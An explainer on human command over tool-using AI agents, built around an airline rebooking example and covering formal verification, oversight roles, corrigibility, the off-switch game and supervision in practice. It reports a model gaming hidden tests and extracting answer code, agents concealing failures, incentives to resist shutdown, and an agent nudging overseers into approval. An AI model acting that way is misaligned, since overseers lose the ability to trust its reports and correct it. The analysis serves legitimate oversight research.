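# Keeping tool-using AI agents under human command: set boundaries, provable safety and assurance from code to deployment

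## What a tool-using agent is and how its actions reach the world

A tool-using AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. It acts through other software, which can change files, send payments, control other computers or move a machine. Most current agents are built around a language model, a neural network that produces text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to give such systems formal guarantees. It reports that agents are already used in software engineering, healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving, where a mistaken action can be irreversible.

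One group of approaches to that risk keeps people in command of the agent, confines it within boundaries it cannot alter, and then tries to prove, or show by other evidence, that the boundaries hold. Any such proof covers only part of the agent and its surroundings, so its value to the people affected by the agent's actions depends on how that part connects to the rest.

### Agents, chatbots and fixed workflows

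An airline might let an agent rebook, cancel and refund tickets and send messages to passengers. Suppose a storm grounds the evening flight to Lisbon and a passenger writes in. A chatbot would explain the rebooking policy and leave her to act on it. A fixed automated workflow would follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as moving her to the next flight if it has a free seat in the same cabin and otherwise sending her to the desk. Anyone can read every branch of that program before it runs. An agent is given tools and a goal, and chooses its steps as it goes. It may look at flights to Porto, ask whether she minds a night in Madrid, and change its plan if a seat is taken.

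The lines between workflows, chatbots and agents blur in practice. A workflow that uses a language model for one job, such as sorting emails into refunds and rebookings, is still a workflow, since the programmer fixed what can follow from each answer. A chatbot with a search tool is a little way toward being an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can achieve harder and more varied goals, work in more complicated surroundings (several parties, several tools, long stretches of time), cope better with the unexpected, and do all this with less human intervention. In the paper, agenticness does not imply consciousness or self-motivation, and people set the goals.

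Some of those goals are open-ended, stating a result and leaving the means to the agent. "Move this booking to flight 418" is a closed instruction. "Get her to Lisbon before noon tomorrow" is open-ended, and "keep complaints about cancellations down this winter" is far more open-ended. Such goals are risky because there can be ways to reach them that nobody thought of. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan.

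Real agents also find unexpected ways to complete tasks. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counted both as cheating, but the test environment did not prevent either.

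### One request, followed to the passenger

Suppose the passenger asks to reach Lisbon before noon. The language model receives one long text containing the airline's instructions, a description of each tool, her booking and her message. It produces more text, part of which is a tool call, a structured request that other software executes, such as `rebook(booking: K7QX2M, flight: 418)`. At this point the request is only text in a computer's memory, and her booking has not changed.

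The harness, the ordinary software that passes the model information and executes its tool calls, turns the model's request into an action. It recognises the request, runs the code behind `rebook`, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task ends. Shavit and colleagues assign this work to the "system deployer", the party that builds and operates the product around the model. Here the deployer is the airline or its supplier, which may be a different company from the one that trained the model.

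Before the harness executes a call, a permission check can compare it with the airline's rules to determine whether the booking belongs to this passenger, whether the refund is under the limit, and whether a member of staff has to approve it. The check may be a few lines of code in the harness or a separate program on another machine.

Below the harness, the operating system controls which files a program can read and which machines it can contact. These controls become relevant to an airline agent when it gets a tool for running programs it has written. Such a program might find a stored password and contact the reservation system directly. The permission check would have no `rebook` call to examine, but the operating system could still block the program from reading the password or reaching the reservation system.

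The reservation system is an outside service with its own rules about fares and free seats. If it accepts the request, it changes the record. If its reply is lost, the harness cannot determine whether the booking went through, and a second attempt may book a second seat.

Finally, the passenger reads a message and sets off for the airport. The seat may exist but be useless to her, because she has 35 minutes to make the connection and uses a wheelchair, or because her son has a separate booking and is still on the grounded flight.

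People can make a safety claim at any of these layers, and each claim can be true while the passenger comes to harm.

| Layer | A possible safety claim | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The language model never requests a refund above €300 | The harness misreads a decimal comma and pays €30,000 |
| Harness | Each tool call runs exactly once, with the arguments in the request | The request names the wrong flight |
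| Permission check | No rebooking cancels the old seat before the new one has a confirmation | A program with the stored password goes around the check |
| Operating system | The agent's programs can reach only the reservation and mail systems | The agent cancels the wrong ticket inside the reservation system |
| Outside service | No two passengers hold the same seat | The passenger cannot make the connection |
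| Passenger and world | She reaches Lisbon before noon | Another storm |

The middle rows concern software whose source code people can read. The top row concerns a neural network. The bottom row, which is the one the traveller cares about, concerns the weather, airport staff and the traveller herself. It is much harder to prove anything about the top and bottom rows.

Failures rarely come from one layer alone. In the cheesecake case, Shavit and colleagues point out that the developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required explicit approval, the user could have declined to delegate purchases, and the airline that sold the ticket could have insisted on a human's consent.

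### Small error rates over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes an error on any one step can still be likely to make one during a long task. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that all n steps in a run succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 steps, and one in 22,000 for 10,000 steps. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), gave the 1,000-step figure as "about a 35% success rate" in December 2026, ITWeb reports, when he launched AWS Greenlight, a product that checks agents' actions against rules. He was promoting a product and his figure is slightly low, but the arithmetic is sound. To complete 1,000 steps without error 99% of the time, an agent must average no more than about one error in 100,000 steps.

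The formula assumes that errors are independent, but often they won't be. An agent that has misunderstood the fare rules will tend to get every refund wrong. In an extreme case, one run in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and the others are flawless. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but 99.9% of runs succeed. However, if the misunderstanding comes from the language model itself, the same mistake may affect every passenger with that type of ticket on the same night.

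It also assumes that no error can be undone. Suppose the agent or a person catches and reverses a share r of the errors before they do damage. The chance of a clean result becomes (1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ. In the 1,000-step example, reversing nine errors in ten raises it from 37% to about 90%, and reversing 99 in 100 raises it to 99%. Where errors can be reversed, reversing nine in ten helps as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many. A mistaken search for flights does no harm, but a cancelled seat on a full flight may go to somebody else within a minute, and no one can unsend a message the passenger has read.

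Most organisations have a person check each step, according to ITWeb, but this helps only when the person spots the error. That can be difficult even for specialists. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took substantial human correction.

The sum also leaves out harm from combinations of steps, because it counts wrong steps one at a time. Dantas and colleagues warn of plans whose effects are "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic". In a rebooking, cancelling the old seat and looking for a new one are both legitimate steps, but cancelling before a new seat is found can leave the passenger with none.

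### How long agents work alone

The newest measurements of how much an agent can do unaided differ widely. METR grades tasks by how long they take a person, and its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the series in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to The Information's account of the update, as relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). But when AI systems designed evaluations for METR, a task that requires judgment, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

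Agents succeed less often on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upward for vague or unsolvable requests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

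Part of the gap comes from the tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real ones: a computer could score them all, none involved other agents, and mistakes had bad consequences in very few. Mistakes in an airline's tasks do have bad consequences, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for it.

An agent given a task that would take a person a week does not necessarily work unsupervised for that long, either. In early 2026, only about one in a thousand turns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran for longer than 42 minutes, according to a passage from Anthropic's research that Ftrain reposted. Users interrupt the agent, and it stops to ask them questions.

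### Testing and proof

The airline will want some assurance before it uses the agent with real passengers, and the usual way to get it is testing. Suppose the airline runs 500 simulated cancellations and the agent never gives up an old seat too early. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.6% would still pass all 500 cases about one time in 20. The test therefore gives fair confidence that the rate is below 0.6%, provided that real passengers resemble the simulated ones. Over 10,000 rebookings, a rate just under that limit would leave about 60 people without a seat.

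A proof covers every case in a mathematical description of the system, including those nobody thought to try. It begins with a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the airline's rule for rebookings could be written ¬cancel W confirm, which means that the agent must not cancel the old seat until the new one is confirmed, and must never cancel it if the confirmation never comes. Dantas and colleagues write π for the agent's plan, a finite sequence of actions, and φ for the safety property, so π ⊨ φ means that the plan satisfies the property.

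Formal verification means proving, with a machine-checked proof, that a mathematical description of a system meets a specification in every case the description covers. For example, the permission check can store whether the new seat in each rebooking is confirmed. This value starts as "no" and changes to "yes" only when the reservation system confirms the seat. The check allows a cancellation only when the value is "yes". No single step from either state can cause a cancellation before a confirmation, so no sequence of steps can, however long it is.

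Compounding errors do not weaken a rule that software enforces in this way. The check blocks every premature cancellation, whether the language model attempts one in 1,000 steps or one at every step. It will not stop the agent from mistakenly booking the passenger to Lisbon, Ohio, because the specification does not mention destinations.

The proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for it to hold for the running system. Here the trusted base includes the program that checked the proof, the compiler and hardware used to run the permission check, and the operating system, which must prevent the agent from rewriting or bypassing the check. It also includes the assumption that a confirmation from the reservation system means the passenger has a seat. If that system reports a place on the waiting list as "confirmed", the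 passenger can be left without a seat even though the proof is still valid.

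## What human command means and why people argue for it

Human command means people's authority and practical ability to set an agent's goals and limits, decide when to use it, and stop or correct it. For example, someone on the airline's staff might notice that "confirmed" sometimes means a place on the waiting list, and stop the agent before it strands more passengers. A stop button helps that person only if they can see that something is wrong. Several related terms cover part of human command, and some apply even where nobody could have caught the mistake.

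### In the loop, on the loop and in command

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written in 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, describes three approaches to human oversight. A human in the loop can step in at each decision the system makes. A human on the loop can intervene in the system's design and monitors it while it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it. At the airline, these three people might be a clerk who approves each refund, a duty manager who watches the night's rebookings, and a director who decides that the agent may handle storm disruption but not children travelling alone.

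*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines these terms differently. There, a human on the loop is a supervisor who has no role in design and intervenes only when necessary, while a human in command sets the system's high-level functioning. Under either usage, the terms describe a person's role in the process, not how well they perform it.

### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but few could define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person's whole task might be to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

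Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so it would have behaved differently if those had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It worked well on the pictures it was given, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An airline agent has the same defect if it gives wheelchair users longer connections only because they happen to buy fares that include longer connections.

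The reasons can be those of designers or legislators as well as the person at the screen, and they can conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can track people's immediate reasons perfectly and fail to track the more distant ones. It might follow every instruction from a night supervisor who wants a shorter queue, but fail to meet the airline's duty to look after stranded passengers.

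Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) describes the purpose as avoiding responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did. Engineers may still find the conditions hard to apply. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), the conditions are high-level requirements, and nobody had yet described the general system properties that would meet them.

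### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is a property of the agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct what they see as a problem, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. Their main example is a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their criteria as follows:

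- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
- Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The ban on causing a shutdown matters because a designer might try to remove an agent's reluctance to shut down by rewarding it for shutting down. If the reward is slightly too large, the agent has a reason to alarm its operators until they press the button. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined met all their criteria.

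An agent can also avoid correction by influencing what its overseer believes. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore requires a corrigible agent to follow the overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. An airline agent that labels doubtful refunds "routine" to get them approved would fail this test, even if it obeyed every refusal.

### Two people who are not in control

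Consider a clerk who approves every refund without reading it, and a manager who can stop the agent but cannot tell when she should.

| Notion | Clerk who approves everything unread | Manager who cannot tell when to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes, because he could refuse any refund | No, because she does not handle individual decisions |
| On the loop | No, because he is not monitoring anything | Yes in form, because she watches and can intervene |
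| In command | Depends on superiors, who may think he reads the refunds | Depends on superiors, who may think she would notice a problem |
| Tracking | His approvals add none, since he would approve a bad refund too | Her interventions add none, since they do not follow from what the agent does |
| Tracing | Possible, if he or his employer knew the risk of not reading | Only if somebody else understands the agent |
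| Corrigibility | Yes, if the agent would accept his refusal | Yes, if the agent would stop |

An agent can be perfectly corrigible in both cases because corrigibility does not depend on how good the overseer is. Tracking could also hold in both cases, but only through other people's work. If the airline's permission check already blocks every bad refund, the unread approvals do no harm, but they only provide someone to blame. Neither person has the practical ability that human command requires.

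### The case for command and its objections

**People give agents imperfect goals.** In an example from Taylor (2016), a system asked for a cure for Parkinson's disease might propose huge numbers of robotic laboratories that would run experiments quickly but severely damage the biosphere. Naive attempts to rule out such plans in a formal objective usually reward other unwanted behaviour. One objection is that modern agents take instructions in ordinary language and can work out much of what people leave unsaid. They can also ask, and Shavit and colleagues count well-timed clarifying questions among the benefits of more agentic systems.

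This makes some absurd misreadings less likely, but people are still needed. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues note in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent could know exactly what a person values and still lack a fact that the person has. The airline's agent may know that families want to travel together but not that the passenger's son is on a separate booking. If the agent asks her, she decides what to do.

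**Some actions cannot be undone.** *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error.

But waiting for approval can also have irreversible effects, since somebody else may take the last seat to Lisbon in the meantime. A sensible design requires approval only where it is worth the wait. The agent can search without permission, hold a seat if the reservation system allows it, and ask before it cancels the existing booking. The passenger can also approve some choices in advance, such as any flight that arrives before noon at no extra cost.

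Writers on weapons disagree about when a person must exercise control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro wants an operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the action in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough for future weapons.

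**An agent pursuing a goal has reason to avoid being stopped.** Stuart Russell's version, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent trying to clear the rebooking queue by six in the morning will clear less of it if the manager pauses it at three. The agent needs only a goal that shutdown would interrupt to have a reason to resist, not a programmed instinct for self-preservation, as some critics claim.

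A better objection is that the argument describes a system that picks whatever action has the highest expected score, and a language model may not work like that. This seriously limits the argument. A model that has learned to finish tasks might also have learned to treat interruptions as obstacles, but whether a particular model has done so needs to be tested. METR observed a model going around a task's tests, which shows that models can pursue a result by forbidden means but is not evidence that they resist shutdown. The premise still gives designers a good reason to check for resistance and not to rely on the agent's cooperation.

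**Someone must be answerable.** Shavit and colleagues want at least one human entity, which can be a company, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. But if compensation is all that matters, command seems unnecessary. The law can make an airline pay for its agent's mistakes whether or not anyone there could have prevented them, and Shavit and colleagues mention proposals to give agents legal personhood and require insurance.

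Compensation prevents further harm only if the party that pays can change the agent. Criminal responsibility usually requires more than causing the harm, such as knowledge, intention and the capacity to act otherwise. Answerability is therefore a reason to give command to the people who design the agent and decide where to use it, rather than to have a clerk review 400 refunds an hour and blame him for the bad ones.

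All four premises raise the question of who should command. Soares and colleagues refer to an agent's creators, and Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) refers to "authorized parties", but neither phrase settles who deserves the authority. The passenger and the airline want different things, and an agent that obeys the airline perfectly might steer the passenger away from a refund she is legally owed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals.

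One reply is that an agent that decides for itself which commands are legitimate will sometimes be wrong, and then nobody can correct it. This is a good reason to want corrigible agents, but only where courts, regulators or the people affected can also correct the commander. Otherwise, a more obedient agent gives more power to whoever commands it.

### The off-switch game

Human overseers also make mistakes, and blocking a good action does harm. The off-switch game is a simple model of when an agent should still defer to a fallible overseer. In the version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

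Suppose a proposed rebooking is worth +10 to the passenger with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the agent acts alone, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A perfect judge would allow the good rebookings and stop the bad ones, so deferring to that judge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If the judge makes the wrong decision at rate e in both kinds of case, deferring is worth

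0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e.

This falls below 7 once e passes 2/11, or about 0.18. Of the 11e lost, 9e comes from good rebookings that the judge wrongly stops.

The clerk who approves everything gives 7, the same as no oversight, before subtracting the value of his time. A manager who stops half of the rebookings at random gives 3.5. If the passenger loses more than 2 by waiting, even a perfect judge is not worth consulting.

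Higher stakes favour deferring. If a bad rebooking costs 80 instead of 20, acting alone is worth only 1 and deferring is worth 9 − 17e, so a judge who errs up to 47% of the time is still worth asking. Greater confidence makes the agent more likely to act alone. If the cost is 20 and the agent thinks the rebooking is good with probability 0.99, it will defer only to a judge who errs less than about 2% of the time.

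But the agent's confidence may be wrong. Suppose it estimates a probability of 0.99 when the true value is 0.9, and the judge errs 5% of the time. The agent will act alone and average 7, when deferring would have averaged 8.45. An overconfident agent therefore has the strongest incentive to bypass people when they could help most.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a perfectly rational human. The agent never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If it is certain what the action is worth, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. They think deference is sometimes wrong, and say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Their model of human error is also more optimistic than a fixed rate e, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes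 when more is at stake.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a cost for the human's messages. They confirm that an agent has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

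*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice to many steps. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and its incentive to ask comes from rewards it learns during the game rather than from built-in uncertainty about what people want. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI*, the Stanford researchers William Overman and Mohsen Bayati designed the game so that an agent learns when to check in with a person, without gaining independence at that person's expense. The airline's agent would learn to seek approval for cancellations on full flights but not for seat searches, though it could learn the wrong rule if its rewards were flawed.

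### What Nayebi's theorems prove

In Nayebi's design, by contrast, the agent defers however confident it is. The agent has five scores, which Nayebi calls utility heads. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, and the weights on the safety scores are so large that no success at the task can make up for acting without approval.

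For example, suppose the task's score can range from −20 to +20 and has a weight of 1. Weights of 83 on waiting, 42 on truthfulness and 41 on avoiding irreversible effects can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The score for waiting is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts, so acting without approval lowers its total score by 2 × 83 = 166. The most it could gain elsewhere is 84 from truthfulness, 41 from low impact and 40 from the task, a total of 165, so it waits.

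By Theorem 1, every optimal policy under these weights in a single round waits whenever it can, keeps the switch working, sends only true messages, and then does the task as well as those limits allow. This holds even when the human judges badly. In the airline example, Nayebi's agent would wait for the manager who stops half of the rebookings at random, and so get 3.5 instead of the 7 it could have had.

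Nayebi proves that neither an agent's deference nor its benefit to people guarantees the other. To show that the agent's average value to people is at least zero, he borrows two assumptions from Carey and Everitt. The overseer must be vigilant, switching the agent off whenever the available information suggests that stopping is better than going ahead, and shutdown must do no harm on average. The clerk who reads nothing is not vigilant. The manager might count as vigilant if she acts sensibly on the little she knows, so the guarantee can be weak.

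Theorem 2 allows for imperfect training. It bounds the chance of a safety failure in one round by C × ε, where ε combines the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. If each of the three gaps is 10 and ε is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 0.3%. In the abstract, Nayebi describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history. This is a stricter condition, because a model that scores well on average can still be badly wrong in a rare case.

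Theorem 3, the guarantee for many rounds, is much weaker than it appears. Nayebi discounts future rewards, so a reward in the next round counts γ times as much as one now. The theorem assumes that each safety gap is larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. But the gap for irreversible effects cannot exceed the weight on that score, and the sum is more than four times that weight. So the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9, meaning the agent barely plans ahead. Larger weights do not help, because they raise both sides of the inequality.

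With γ that low, the bound on failure also grows very quickly. Over ten rounds, it contains a factor of more than 400 million, so it is useful only if the learned scores and the planning are almost perfect. The promise of net benefit over many rounds also requires every safe round to produce the highest possible task value, and even then it holds only if there is no error.

Nayebi also considers agents that outsiders have modified. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually finishes running. Always predicting the misbehaviour would require determining which programs finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. It is still possible to prove that a particular agent or a simple permission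 check is safe, and Nayebi argues that checks over a fixed number of steps remain feasible.

Applying any of this to the airline's agent would take considerable work. Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability that a language model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness by fact-checking its answers. He acknowledges that the signals for truthfulness and low impact work in conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and that agents which use tools for hours will need richer training data. Theorem 1 is sound for an ideal agent in one round and shows how a designer could rank deference above the task, but it does not show that a trained language model has that ranking. Holtman earlier proved that a safety layer added to a score-maximising agent works in a large set of non-hostile environments, but a hostile environment may contain forces strong enough to break it.

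### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They rank AI systems on five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of a program, and at the third, it picks tools and their inputs. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop, but people still decide which tools exist. The airline's agent is at this level. At the fifth, the model creates and runs new code.

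Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks grow at each level of autonomy as people give more control to the system. Errors feed into later steps, a hijacked agent can reach more accounts, and steps that look safe alone can combine to cause harm. At the first four levels, developers can limit the damage because they control which code the agent can reach, but an agent that writes its own code can create security holes they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would depart further from current agents by explaining and predicting without pursuing goals.

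Mitchell and colleagues concluded that risk rises with autonomy after analysing claims about agents in research, product marketing and news reports. They did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, so their conclusion is a reasoned judgement, not an experimental result. It is most convincing for security, where an agent's ability to run new code clearly gives an attacker more options.

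People argue for more autonomy because of its benefits. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a radiology tool that could write reports and ask patients basic follow-up questions without supervision, leaving the radiologist time for many more patients. They do not claim that such benefits outweigh the risks. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents could treat customers more consistently than people do, since moods and hunger do not affect agents. They also discuss the view that fully autonomous systems could offset human error or help with problems such as climate change, but they argue that even a very capable general system should leave people with some control.

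Autonomy can also be compatible with command. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers can and should combine higher levels of autonomy with human control, because people can exercise control through limits they set in advance. The off-switch game supports this when the stakes are low or the human is a poor judge, since asking every time then makes the outcome worse. Neither argument requires people to give up the ability to intervene, so both support fewer approvals more strongly than agents that nobody can stop.

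Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues define the term by reference to code that goes beyond limits set in advance, but they place any agent that writes and runs new code at the top level of their scale. By that scale, ordinary programming agents such as Claude Code are already fully autonomous, and the claim that they have no clear benefit is hard to defend. The position is much stronger under the narrower definition, which covers only agents whose code can escape the limits that people set.

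The scale also ranks agents by who controls the program, which is a poor guide to how much damage they can do. An agent that writes and runs its own programs on a sealed computer, with no network or passwords, ranks above one whose only tool can send any sum to any account, even though the second agent could empty the airline's bank account.

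## Whether people can supervise agents in practice

To supervise an agent, a person has to see what it is doing, have time to judge it, know enough to recognise a mistake, and be able to stop or reverse it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make all of this difficult, and that prolonged use of them weakens the skills that supervision needs. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the earlier case against fully autonomous agents, but the 2026 paper's argument applies to much more ordinary ones, including the airline's.

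### What overseers can see

An agent produces more text than anyone can read while it works, including its reasoning, its plans, its tool calls and the replies it gets. Its own account of its work can also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, and in which a model's stated reasoning left out what had driven its answer. For example, a clerk who reads "Passenger rebooked, connection confirmed" would not learn about the 35 minutes or the wheelchair.

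People cope by taking shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 16 of whom used agents several times a week. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. But they had trouble reviewing its code, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky because a model can cheat on tests, as METR found. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews cannot show how common the shortcuts are. Still, these were experienced users, and there is little reason to expect novices to review more carefully.

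The timing of checks also matters. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early mistake is easier to fix before later work depends on it.

### The cost of approving every step

Suppose the airline's agent makes 100,000 booking changes a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 833 hours a day, or about 104 eight-hour shifts without breaks. If each clerk checked 400 an hour, the airline would need only about 31 shifts, but each check would last nine seconds, which is probably too short to discover that the passenger's son has a separate booking.

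The work is also monotonous. If one change in 1,000 is wrong, 100 bad changes come through each day, but a clerk who spends 30 seconds on each request reviews 960 per shift and sees about one bad change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both name approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and start to approve without looking, as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

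The airline could reduce the work by having people review only irreversible changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, the airline would have 800 changes a day to review, which would take less than seven hours. An airline's share is probably higher, because a seat cancelled on a full flight may be impossible to get back. If one change in ten is irreversible, review would take about 83 hours a day, or ten shifts, which is still a manageable team. However, the team would not see harmful changes that the software wrongly sorts as reversible.

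### How people approve and interrupt

In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in as they gain experience.

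The numbers fit that reading, but they don't show that people interrupt at the right moments. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, people took the work back, half because they had enough help to continue alone and half because they wanted to do the next step themselves. Among Anthropic's other customers, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. All of this data comes from one company's products, mostly for programming, and Anthropic's own model did much of the classifying.

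Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports a headline approval rate of 93% for agents' permission requests. A high rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. A more useful measure is how often people approve requests they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured this by having agents attempt actions beyond their task. In its initial randomised sample, the 34 people who reviewed actions step by step approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%.

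A reviewer this unreliable can still be worth having. In the off-switch example, letting the agent act alone was worth 7 to the passenger. A clerk who misses 40% of the bad rebookings but never blocks a good one raises the value to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 20 = 8.2. The gain disappears if she blocks more than about 13% of the good ones, or if the wait reduces the value to the passenger by more than 1.2.

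### Whether using agents erodes skill

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and human help is most needed. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. In a Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors whose clinics introduced software that spots growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns that the comparison was not randomised, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain the fall.

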